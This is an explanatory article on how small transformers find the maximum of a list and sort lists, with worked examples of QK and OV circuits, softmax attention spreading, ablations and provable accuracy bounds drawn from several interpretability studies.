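# How small transformers sort, copy and reverse lists

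## The tasks, the models and how their weights are read

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers) and computes a score for every token that might come next. The language models behind chatbots are transformers with billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers also train tiny transformers, with a few thousand weights, to do simple tasks on lists of numbers, then examine the weights to find out what procedure they carry out. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers.

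### Five tasks

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 17 42 8 23, with the answer 42 |
| Sorting | 8 3 5 SEP 3 5 8 |
| Copying | 14 23 6 9 SEP 14 23 6 9 |
| Reversing | 14 23 6 9 SEP 9 6 23 14 |
| Counting upward | 14 19 SEP 14 15 16 17 18 19 |

SEP is the special token that separates the input list from the output list. The sorting example comes from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025). The three below it come from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which extracts short programs from trained transformers. In the counting task, the input contains only the two endpoints. The maximum task doesn't need a separator because the answer is a single number, which the model can give at the last position of the list.

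For the other four tasks, the model produces its output one number at a time. At SEP it predicts the first number of the answer, which is added to the sequence before the model predicts the next one. Training ignores the model's predictions before SEP, since the next number in a random list can't be predicted. Huang and colleagues also put an end token after the answer, so their models have to stop at the right point. Urdshals and Urdshals, whose lists all have the same length, don't require this.

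These tasks are appealing because anyone can compute the right answer, and researchers can test every possible input for the smallest versions. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's matrices contain 8,320 weights in total, and there are $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They tested 151 trained models on every input and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. In a bootcamp project in January 2023, Qi and Zhong had a model with about 15,000 weights sort ten different numbers chosen from fifteen. There are only 3,003 possible sorted lists, and the model got every one right, though Qi and Zhong did not test every input order of the ten numbers.

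Testing a model on every possible list quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible lists grows. One experiment in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of 32 different numbers out of 512. There are more than $10^{50}$ such lists, so a test can only sample them, and a model can score 100% on the sample while failing on some rare kind of list. Knowing how the model works helps to find those lists.

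Several of the models come from public puzzles. In 2023, Callum McDougall ran the series *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* alongside ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. Each puzzle was a small trained model, and readers tried to work out its algorithm. The October 2023 puzzle was a sorting model with one layer and two attention heads, and Urdshals and Urdshals took their set-up from it. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* revived the format in 2026, with weights that anyone can download. The April puzzle, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), has a one-layer model that finds the largest of several single digits and a two-layer model that does the same for numbers up to 99, each given as two separate digits. The May puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), is a two-layer model with 9,600 weights that reads ten symbols and predicts how many distinct ones there are.

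### From tokens to logits

The simplest of these models is a one-layer, attention-only transformer with a single attention head. An attention head is the part of a transformer that, at each position, takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The computation at position $i$ goes as follows.

1. Each token has its own row of numbers in an embedding matrix $W_E$. Many models add a second row of numbers that depends on the position. The result is a vector $x_i$, which has 32 entries in the model of Gross and colleagues.
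2. Multiplying $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ gives the query $q_i$, the vector a position uses to look for information. Multiplying the vector $x_j$ of each available position by $W_K$ gives a key $k_j$, by which the query can find that position.
3. The attention score of position $j$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' length to keep it in a convenient range. Call it $s_{ij}$.
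4. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$.
5. Each available position also has a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. The head averages the values with the weights $a_{ij}$, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to $x_i$.
6. Multiplying this sum by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one number for every possible output. These numbers are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

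Softmax is the only step that needs a calculator. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, 5, 8 and 3, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.665 for the 5, 0.245 for the 8 and 0.090 for the 3.

Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Bigger differences concentrate the weight on the highest score. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the weight on the 5 rises to 0.950. Adding seven tokens that each score 0 to the original scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the sum to 18.107 and lowers the weight on the 5 from 0.665 to 0.408, even though its own score hasn't changed. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the right number in a short list but fail to do so in a long one, unless its scores are far enough apart.

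### The QK and OV circuits

The six steps contain a lot of matrices, and none of them means much alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that they combine into two tables that people can read, because the rows and columns are tokens. In the notation of Urdshals and Urdshals the tables are

$$\text{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}, \qquad \text{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U .$$

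The QK circuit shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. For example, the entry in row 3, column 5 is the score (before scaling) that a 5 in the list receives when the current token is 3. The OV circuit shows how attending to a token changes the logit of each possible output. The current token also affects the logits through a direct path, $W_E W_U$, which bypasses the head. This path's contribution is negligible in the models of Gross and colleagues.

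Researchers draw the tables as heatmaps, with large entries bright. A bright diagonal in the OV circuit means that attending to a number raises that number's logit, so the head copies whatever it attends to. In the example, suppose the OV circuit adds 10 to the logit of the attended number and nothing to any other. With attention weights of 0.665 on 5, 0.245 on 8 and 0.090 on 3, the head adds 6.65, 2.45 and 0.90 to their logits, and the model outputs 5.

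A bright diagonal in the QK circuit means that each number attends to other occurrences of itself. In sorting models, the bright band instead lies just beside the diagonal, on the entries for slightly larger numbers, which is how these models find the next number to output.

The tables of list models are small enough to check every row. The main model in Urdshals and Urdshals has a vocabulary of 52 tokens, so each table has 2,704 entries. Elhage and colleagues studied language models with about 50,000 tokens, for which a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they had to use summary statistics to decide whether a head copies. They warn that no such statistic is conclusive, since a table can look like copying on average and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head attends to.

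Comparing entries from different rows of the QK table is meaningless, because adding a constant to a whole row changes nothing after softmax. Qi and Zhong shift each row so that its largest entry is zero before plotting it. If the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, the attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The QK table above shows only the first part, so it describes the head well only where the other three are small.

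Having two separate tables also limits what a single head can do. The current token affects where the head attends, but not how attending to a given token changes the logits. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head attends to "keep" in both "keep … in" and "keep … at". If this raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in".

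Extra heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their contributions to the logits add up. A second layer changes more, because its queries and keys include the output of the first layer's heads, so its attention can depend on a token's context as well as the token itself. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. These heads look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Many transformers also have an MLP after each attention layer, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately and does not reduce to a table of this kind.

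### Masks and positional encodings

In a model with causal attention, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The program sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Causal attention suits models that write their answer one token at a time, since later tokens do not exist yet when the model makes its prediction. With bidirectional attention, every position can attend to every other. Qi and Zhong built sorting models of both kinds. Their causal model writes the sorted list after a separator. Their bidirectional model has no separator and outputs the smallest number at the first position of the list, the next smallest at the second, and so on. It outputs all the numbers at once, so it cannot use one output to predict another.

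Attention has no built-in sense of order. In a one-layer model without further help, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the output at the last position unchanged. That does no harm when the task is to find a maximum or to sort, but it makes copying impossible. The usual remedy is a positional encoding, any device that tells a transformer where in the sequence a token stands. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine of them. Four arrangements matter for the list models:

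- Learned absolute positions give each place in the sequence its own trained vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding.
- Some models have no positional encoding at all, an arrangement known as NoPE. If they have two or more layers, the causal mask still lets some information about order through, because each position has a different stretch of the sequence available to it.
- RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens.
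- ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score that grows in proportion to the distance.

RoPE and ALiBi act only on the attention weights. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Under Repetition* that both methods leave the values a head retrieves unchanged, which becomes a problem when a list repeats the same token many times.

### Longer lists, ablations and seeds

Length generalization is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) give the example of training on additions of 10-digit numbers and testing on 20-digit ones. Length generalization is possible because the same matrices apply at every position and softmax accepts any number of scores. One set of weights therefore defines a procedure for lists of every length, although that procedure may be wrong on long lists. Huang and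 colleagues train on inputs of up to 50 tokens and test on up to 150, while Gatmiry and colleagues mostly train on lists of exactly 16 numbers and test on every length up to the size of the vocabulary.

Transformers with learned absolute positions can generalize to longer inputs if training covers the later positions. A model trained only on short inputs placed at the start never trains the vectors for those positions. Huang and colleagues therefore shifted their training lists by random offsets, so that every position vector got some training. Their one-layer, one-head sorting model was right on 100% of test inputs between 51 and 150 tokens long. Gatmiry and colleagues' claim that length generalization requires the absence of positional encodings is therefore too strong.

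Accuracy figures from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers count correct tokens and others count an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct. The difference is large for long lists. If a model gets each number right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a whole list of 50 numbers right only about 60% of the time.

To find out which parts of a model matter for a task, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the part's contribution with zeros. When Gross and colleagues did this to the part of the attention score that depends on the positions of the listed numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part was not useful. Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average. One solver's write-up of the May puzzle, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp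 Puzzle*, applies mean ablation to the four heads in the second layer, each of which handles its own group of symbols. Ablating a head reduced accuracy to 0% on inputs that contained symbols from its group and left it at 100% on inputs that did not. This is much better evidence of what a head does than a drop in overall accuracy, which would show only that the head matters.

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights and sometimes different procedures, so analyzing one trained model may reveal little about another. Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism on one model, then checked it against measurements from all 151 of their models. Gatmiry and colleagues keep the training data in the same order and vary only the starting weights, so any difference between their models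 must come from those weights.

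## Finding the largest number in a list

A textbook program finds a maximum by reading the list from left to right, remembering the largest number so far and replacing it whenever a larger one turns up. A one-layer transformer has no loop, so it can't work this way. At the last position all the numbers are available at once, and the head has to pick out the largest with a single weighted average. The procedure that it learns has two steps:

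1. Give each number an attention weight that grows exponentially with its value.
2. Copy: raise the logit of each number in proportion to the attention it receives.

If the scores fell as the numbers rose, the same two steps would find the minimum.

### What the weights show

Gross and colleagues trained each of their 151 models on 384,000 random lists of four numbers, less than 2.5% of the possible lists. The figures below are averages over all 151.

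The QK circuit of each model is a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number in the list, and 64 columns. Gross and colleagues simplified it using singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of components, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The decomposition also gives the size of each component. The largest has a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the table is almost entirely one component.

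The column in that component is nearly constant, with every entry close to 1/8. All 64 rows of the table are therefore nearly the same, and the last number in the list has almost no influence on where the head attends. The component's row rises steadily, so increasing a listed number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average. Since $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$, the number 41 gets about 3.44 times as much attention as 40, and 42 gets about 11.8 times as much as 40.

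In the OV circuit, attending to a number raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other logit. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row except for the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, which the models copy unreliably. This rarely matters, because a number that small is the maximum only if all four numbers are that small. There are $7^4 = 2{,}401$ such lists, about one in 7,000. A training set of 384,000 random lists contains only about 55 of them, which may be why the models never learned to copy these numbers reliably.

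Take the list 17 42 8 23. The score of 42 exceeds the score of 23 by $19 \times 1.236 \approx 23.5$, so 42 gets about 16 billion times as much attention as 23, and the other two numbers get even less. The head therefore copies 42.

### When the runner-up repeats

Numbers that are close together are harder, especially if the second-largest number occurs several times. Suppose that a list contains its maximum once and $n$ copies of the runner-up, and that the maximum's score is higher by a margin $s$. Dividing every exponential in the softmax by that of the runner-up leaves $e^s$ for the maximum and 1 for each copy. The attention weights are then

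$$a_{\max} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}, \qquad a_{\text{copies}} = \frac{n}{e^s + n}.$$

The copies all raise the same logit, so their weights add up. If copying is perfect, the maximum gets the largest logit only when $e^s > n$, so the margin $s$ must exceed $\log n$ (the natural logarithm).

For two adjacent numbers, such as 41 and 40, the margin is 1.236:

| Copies of 40 | Attention on 41 | Output |
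|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 41 |
| 2 | 63% | 41 |
| 3 | 53% | 41 |
| 4 | 46% | 40 |
| 10 | 26% | 40 |

A list of four numbers can contain at most three copies of the runner-up, so this rule works for every list of the length used in training. The smallest margin needed is $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, and the models' margin of 1.236 is not far above it. The rule gives the wrong answer on the list 40 40 41 40 40, which contains four copies of the runner-up.

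The maximum can outweigh more copies of the runner-up when the gap between the two numbers is larger. It can outweigh 11 copies when the gap is 2, and 40 when the gap is 3. If no number repeats, the maximum keeps at least 71% of the attention at any list length, because the weights of the smaller numbers form a shrinking geometric series even if the list contains all of them.

This calculation ignores the rest of the OV circuit, in which attending to 40 also changes the logit of 41, and assumes every step equals the average of 1.236. A real model might fail with three copies of the second-largest number or still succeed with four.

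Random tests would barely reveal the weakness. Gross and colleagues also trained separate models on lists of five, ten and twenty numbers, and estimated from samples that the models were right 99.90%, 99.88% and 99.5% of the time. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible lists of five, only 315 consist of one number and four copies of the number just below it. Getting all 315 wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than a millionth.

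### Why attention spreads out in long lists

The problem with repeated runners-up is one case of a general limit on softmax attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on each item shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

The proof is short. Let all the scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and let the list have $n$ items. The exponential of any one score is at most $e^M$, and the sum of all the exponentials is at least $n e^m$. So the weight on any item is at most

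$$\frac{e^M}{n e^m} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}.$$

The numerator is fixed while $n$ grows. The scores in a transformer stay within fixed bounds if its vocabulary is finite, because it starts from finitely many embeddings and the later layers, which are continuous functions and weighted averages, keep bounded vectors bounded. The result therefore covers every head, in every layer, that attends to the whole input.

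How soon this matters depends on the spread of the scores, $M - m$. In the models of Gross and colleagues the spread is about $63 \times 1.236 \approx 78$, and because $e^{78}$ is so large, the bound rules out nothing until a list has more than $10^{33}$ numbers. The arithmetic for repeated runners-up predicts a failure at five. The two differ because the general bound compares the largest possible number with the smallest, whereas the hard lists contain numbers that are next to each other. Veličković and colleagues use the same kind of list, with one maximum among many copies of a smaller number, to show that spreading causes wrong answers. They prove that a one-head model must eventually misread either this list or a list made up only of the smaller number.

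Language models can have much smaller spreads. When Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, the average spread across its heads was 5.69. By the formula above, a head with that spread can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens.

They also measured the effect on accuracy. Each item in their task has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the model has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. The model has one attention head, with small MLPs before and after it. Veličković and colleagues trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on much larger sets:

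| Items | Accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 10%, so accuracy at 16,384 items is barely above chance. Some of the decline comes from the spacing of the priorities rather than the number of items itself. The priorities can be any fraction between 0 and 1, so they get closer together as the set grows. The top two are on average 0.06 apart with 16 items and 0.00006 apart with 16,384. In a list of whole numbers, two different values are always at least 1 apart.

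The right-hand column shows the remedy that Veličković and colleagues propose. Softmax can divide the scores by a number called the temperature before taking exponentials, and a temperature below 1 increases the differences between scores, which concentrates the attention. Their method measures how spread out the attention is on each input and lowers the temperature accordingly, using a formula that they fitted to examples where the right item did not have the highest score. The method requires no retraining, but the largest gain in accuracy is only about 4 percentage points. They call it ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

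A temperature of zero would put all the attention on the item with the highest score, whatever the length of the list. Veličković and colleagues advise against this for a model that is already trained, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score in large sets, and the right item would then lose the attention it still gets. The models of Gross and colleagues look like better candidates, since their scores rise steadily with the numbers. The largest number should therefore have the highest score even in a very long list, leaving the spread of attention across other items as the only problem.

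Another remedy, which Veličković and colleagues credit to earlier work, is to multiply the scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is now the length of the list. In the idealised arithmetic this always works for whole numbers, because a margin of 1.236 becomes $1.236 \log n$, which is more than $\log n$, so the maximum outweighs any number of copies that fit in the list. The multiplier does not depend on how concentrated the attention already is. More recently, *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proposed a temperature for models that predict a quantity from a set of items. It depends on how much the items in a sample differ from one another, because attention in these models goes flat when the items are too alike, even if there are few of them.

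### Proving how accurate a model is

Since random tests can miss rare failures, Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that cover every possible list. They prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, meaning that it gets at least a fraction $b$ of all possible lists right. Each proof combines a program that computes $b$ from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that $b$ can't be higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are (setting aside rounding errors in the arithmetic). Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is a measure of the proof's length.

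Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this. The averages over the 151 models for three of them are:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The models are the same in all three rows. A bound of 70.2% means this proof shows that they get at least 70.2% of lists right. They may also get the other 29.8% right.

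The brute-force proof tests the model on every possible list. It requires no understanding of the model, but for lists of twenty numbers it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

The cubic proof uses the fact that a head computes a weighted average. Take the list 17 42 8 23 again. The maximum is 42, the last number is 23, and the other two numbers, 17 and 8, each pull the answer away from 42. If 17 does more harm, replacing the 8 with another 17 can't help the model. So if the model is right on both 17 42 17 23 and 8 42 8 23, it must also be right on the original list. This explanation leaves out the small effects of position, for which the proof assumes the worst case. The proof therefore only needs to check lists made up of the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. The number of such combinations grows with the cube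 of the vocabulary size, however long the lists are. For lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy and takes less than two minutes.

A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to use facts about how the head works. The attention score depends mainly on the size of the listed number and hardly at all on the last number. The sub-cubic proof can therefore group together all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them. If the list contains a smaller number too close to the maximum, the proof counts the list as a failure. With a minimum gap of 3, for example, every list that has 42 as its maximum and also contains 41 or 40 counts as a failure.

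Assuming the worst separately for each part of a model can also be too pessimistic. Suppose two parts depend on the same number in the list, and one does the most harm when this number is 3 and the other when it is 60. No list can produce both worst cases at once, so adding them overstates the possible harm. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the number's average effect from one part and adding it to the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

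Gross and colleagues argue that such proofs can measure how good an explanation is, because an explanation that captures more of what the model does should give a better bound for a proof of the same length. The evidence loosely fits this. Some of the proofs replace the QK circuit with its one large component, and these tend to give better bounds for models in which the other components are smaller. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the size of the other components accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. They could not shorten the proofs in this way for the OV circuit, which copies 64 numbers through vectors with only 32 entries. They could not explain how the matrices do this, so all their proofs had to multiply the matrices out in full.

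### Why small errors compound

The QK circuit is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues tried to replace each matrix with its largest component and bound the resulting error. Each error is small, but a proof has to allow for every way the errors might combine.

For example, multiplying the row $(1, -1)$ by a matrix whose two rows are both $(3, 0)$ gives $(0, 0)$, because the contributions cancel. One of the shortcuts in the proofs avoids the multiplication by adding up the differences between the largest and smallest entries in each row of the matrix, here 3 and 3, ignoring the minus sign in $(1, -1)$. It therefore allows for a difference of up to 6 between the entries of the result, when the true difference is 0.

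With several matrices in a row, the excess multiplies. For the leftover error in the QK circuit, the largest difference within a row is about 1.8, according to slides published by Topos Institute (2024). Applying the shortcut to part of the product gives a limit of 5.7, and applying it to one matrix after another gives 97, more than fifty times the true value. With a limit that loose, the proof can't guarantee anything useful about accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why their errors cancel.

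Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, avoided this problem by estimating accuracy without a proof, using a similar one-head model that finds the largest of ten numbers. The method works out the likely range of attention scores and logits from the weights, and treats quantities as independent where their exact relationship would be too hard to follow. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.99990, and the estimate was 0.99992. When Wu made worse models by adding random noise to the weights, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. An estimate can be too high or too low, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy. Wu also considered only lists of ten different numbers, which excludes every list where the second-largest number is repeated.

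The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, expects more from estimates than from proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large neural networks as unworkable in the long term, and the work on short proofs as a useful step towards alternatives.

### The Bau Lab puzzles

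The two models in Bau Lab's April 2026 puzzle provide another test of the procedure, since other people trained them and both get 100% accuracy. The one-layer model, which reads single digits, has four attention heads. *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention* (2026), an unfinished analysis, reports where each head attends from the position where the model gives its answer, over 10,000 sample lists. One head put 99% of its attention on the largest digit, and the digit it attended to most was the largest in every list. Two others put 17% and 44% of their attention on the largest digit and most of the rest on special tokens. The fourth attended only to special tokens.

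This fits the attention half of the procedure. The analysis does not test the copying half, and the next step is to check whether the head's OV circuit has a bright diagonal. A bright diagonal would not show how much the model relies on this head, because three other heads also add to the logits. Measuring that reliance would require an ablation.

The two-layer model reads each number as a tens digit and a units digit. A head that attended most to large digits would pick out the 9 in 39 even when the list also contains 40. A natural guess is that the first layer combines each number's two digits into one vector and the second layer attends to the largest number. If each digit added separately to the score, raising the tens digit by one would have to increase the score more than raising the units digit by nine, so that 40 scores higher than 39. Submissions closed on April 30, 2026, but no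 public solution seems to exist, so it is still an open question whether the model works this way.

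## Sorting distinct numbers by looking up the next larger one

A one-layer model can sort by repeating a search much like the one for a maximum. After writing a number, it searches the list for the smallest number above the one it has just written, and writes that next. This rule is next-larger lookup. For a list $L$ of different numbers and a current token $t$, it is

$$\text{next}(t) = \min\{x \in L : x > t\}, \qquad \text{next}(\text{SEP}) = \min L .$$

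On the list 7 5 12 3 it runs as follows:

| Current token | Listed numbers above it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 3, 5, 7, 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 7, 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | none | none needed |

SEP behaves like a number smaller than any in the list, so the first step is to find the minimum. After 12, there is no larger number to look up. The head still has to attend to something, so the model makes a meaningless prediction. This does no harm in the models of Urdshals and Urdshals, because the sorted list is already complete and training ignores the prediction at the last number.

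The rule depends only on the last number written. Suppose a list contains 3, 5 and 7 but not 6. If a model writes 7 right after 3, it will never write 5, because later lookups only consider numbers above 7. If it writes 6 instead of 5, the next lookup still gives 7, so only one entry is wrong. Trained models may not recover this way, since their training sequences never contain mistakes. The rule also produces a repeated number only once, so lists with repeats need a different procedure.

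### Why the numbers already written do no harm

Once the model has written 3 and 5, the sequence is 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5, and the head can attend to all seven tokens. Both 3 and 5 now appear twice. As Urdshals and Urdshals explain, the copies after SEP don't affect the result. The model writes its output in ascending order, so nothing in the output is larger than the current token, and the rule only considers larger numbers. The only numbers above 5 are therefore in the input list, where each appears once.

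The head doesn't need to distinguish the tokens before SEP from those after it, or use positions at all. Qi and Zhong gave their model position vectors, but the positions of the keys hardly affected its attention scores. The position of the query favoured larger numbers towards the end of the output, where they belong, but too weakly to disturb the lookup. The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues have no positional encoding.

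### How the weights find the next number

The QK circuit has two jobs. It has to give very low scores to numbers that are not above the current one, which acts as a filter. Among the larger numbers, it has to give the highest score to the nearest. An idealised version of the table is

$$s(t,k) = \begin{cases} -c\,(k-t) & \text{if } k > t, \\ -F & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the current number, $k$ is the number that might receive attention, $c$ is the slope and $F$ is large. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to.

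Suppose the slope is 1, the list is 7 5 12 3, and the current number is 5. The score is −2 for 7 and −7 for 12, so 7 gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much attention as 12. If the filter removes everything else, 7 gets 99.3% of the total attention. The OV circuit raises the logit of 7, and the model writes 7.

The current number determines which numbers pass the filter, but how attention is divided among those that pass depends only on the distances between them. Urdshals and Urdshals give the example of a sorted list containing 10, 12 and 15. When the current number is 10, the score of 12 exceeds that of 15 by three times the slope. With a slope of 1 and no other candidates, 12 gets 95% of the attention. If the candidates were 12 and 13, 12 would get only 73%. Even if the list contained every number from 11 upward, 11 would get at least 63%. Repeated runners-up make the maximum-finding models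 fail, but they can't occur here because all the numbers are different.

This table is more complicated than the one for finding a maximum. In the models of Gross and colleagues, nearly the whole QK table was a single component, and all its rows ranked the numbers in the same order. Any two rows of a one-component table must rank the numbers in the same order or in reverse. Sorting needs more than one component because its rows must differ in other ways. For example, the row for 3 should rank 5 first, then 7, then 12, while the row for 5 should rank 7 first, then 12, then 5.

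The rows should still resemble one another, each shifted one place from the row above. Urdshals and Urdshals argue in an earlier write-up of their work, *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* (2024), that only the difference between two numbers should matter for sorting them, except near the ends of the range. A table with this property has stripes parallel to its diagonal. They measured how striped their models' tables were and found that the stripes generally became clearer during training, even after accuracy stopped improving.

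### Evidence from trained models

Three analyses from 2023 found this combination of filtering, ranking and copying, each in a different model. The earliest two date from January. For their hackathon entry, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly trained one-layer, attention-only models on lists without repeats. They found that the head attends to numbers in the unsorted list that are larger than the current one, giving more weight to the closer ones. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and models with more heads developed more complicated procedures.

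Later work supports the title's claim that one head is enough. Urdshals and Urdshals report in *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* that a one-head model trained on lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. Its QK and OV circuits had the expected form.

Bagiński and Kolly also studied zero-layer models, which have no attention. These models have only the direct path from the current token to the logits, so the content of the list can't affect their predictions. Their best strategy is to start every sorted list with 0 and to guess $t+1$ after writing $t$, because 1 is the most common gap in a sorted random list. For ten numbers between 0 and 50, each guess is right with probability 10/51, or about 20%. For ten numbers between 0 and 14, the probability is 10/15, or 67%.

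Qi and Zhong used the second of these tasks. A model could therefore get two thirds of the individual numbers right without looking at the list, so accuracy on individual numbers would be weak evidence of sorting. Accuracy on whole lists is much better evidence, since the guessing strategy gets only one of the 3,003 sorted lists right, the list from 0 to 9. Qi and Zhong's model got all 3,003 right.

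That model has one causal attention head and no normalization, and Qi and Zhong trained it on about 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists. They expected the training data to include every sorted list at least once, but argue from the model's weights that it didn't simply memorize them. The QK circuit is roughly upper-triangular, so almost all the attention goes to numbers larger than the current one, and the smaller of these get more of it. The largest entries of the OV circuit are on the diagonal, so the head copies the numbers it attends to.

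McDougall's October 2023 puzzle used lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. In the solution McDougall published the following month, each number attends to the next larger number in the list, and SEP attends to the smallest. The two heads copy what they attend to and divide the range of numbers between them. McDougall also reports an exception to the lookup rule and a type of list that the model gets wrong.

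### When the wrong number gets more attention

The exception involves three listed numbers $x < y < z$ that are close together. After writing $x$, the model should attend mostly to $y$, but it often attends more to $z$. It still writes $y$, although it would write $z$ and skip $y$ if the OV circuit only copied. Vlad K, who sent in the best solution to the puzzle, noticed this and worked out why.

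The entries beside the diagonal of the OV circuit explain this. Attending to a number raises its own logit a lot, raises the logits of the numbers just below it a little, and lowers the logits of those just above it. Attending to $z$ therefore raises the logit of $y$, while attending to $y$ lowers the logit of $z$.

For an example with made-up numbers, suppose the list contains 20, 21 and 23, and the model has just written 20. The head puts 45% of its attention on 21 and 55% on 23. Attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit, adds 3 to each of the three numbers just below it, and subtracts 3 from each of the three just above it. These contributions, multiplied by the attention weights, are:

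| Possible output | From attending to 21 | From attending to 23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.35 | +1.65 | 3.00 |
| 21 | +4.50 | +1.65 | 6.15 |
| 22 | −1.35 | +1.65 | 0.30 |
| 23 | −1.35 | +5.50 | 4.15 |

The model correctly writes 21. With copying alone, 23 would have won by 5.5 to 4.5.

More generally, let the head put a share $a$ of its attention on $y$ and the rest on $z$. Attending to a number adds $D$ to its own logit, adds $b$ to the numbers just below and subtracts $u$ from the numbers just above. Then $y$ beats $z$ when

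$$aD + (1-a)\,b > (1-a)\,D - a\,u, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{D-b}{2D+u-b}.$$

With $D = 10$ and $b = u = 3$, the right-hand side is 0.35. The correct number can therefore be the top prediction with just over 35% of the attention, whereas pure copying would require more than 50%.

This bias towards smaller numbers is safe because the filter removes everything up to the current number, so the right answer is always the smallest remaining number. If some attention went to $x$, however, the same bias would make the right answer less likely, because attending to $x$ lowers the logits of the numbers just above it, including $y$.

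The correction also means that someone who looked only at where the heads attend would predict mistakes on close numbers that the model doesn't make. Next-larger lookup, in which the head attends to the right number and copies it, is therefore a simplification of how this model sorts close numbers. The model still computes the same function on them, but the QK and OV circuits together choose the smallest candidate.

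The one-head model in *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* also develops stripes beside the diagonal of its OV circuit. They replace a noisier off-diagonal pattern around training step 1,000, long after the model has reached 100% accuracy, so the model can sort without clean stripes. It is unclear whether the model uses the stripes as McDougall describes, since Urdshals and Urdshals interpret them as a sign that the solution has become simpler and more uniform across the range.

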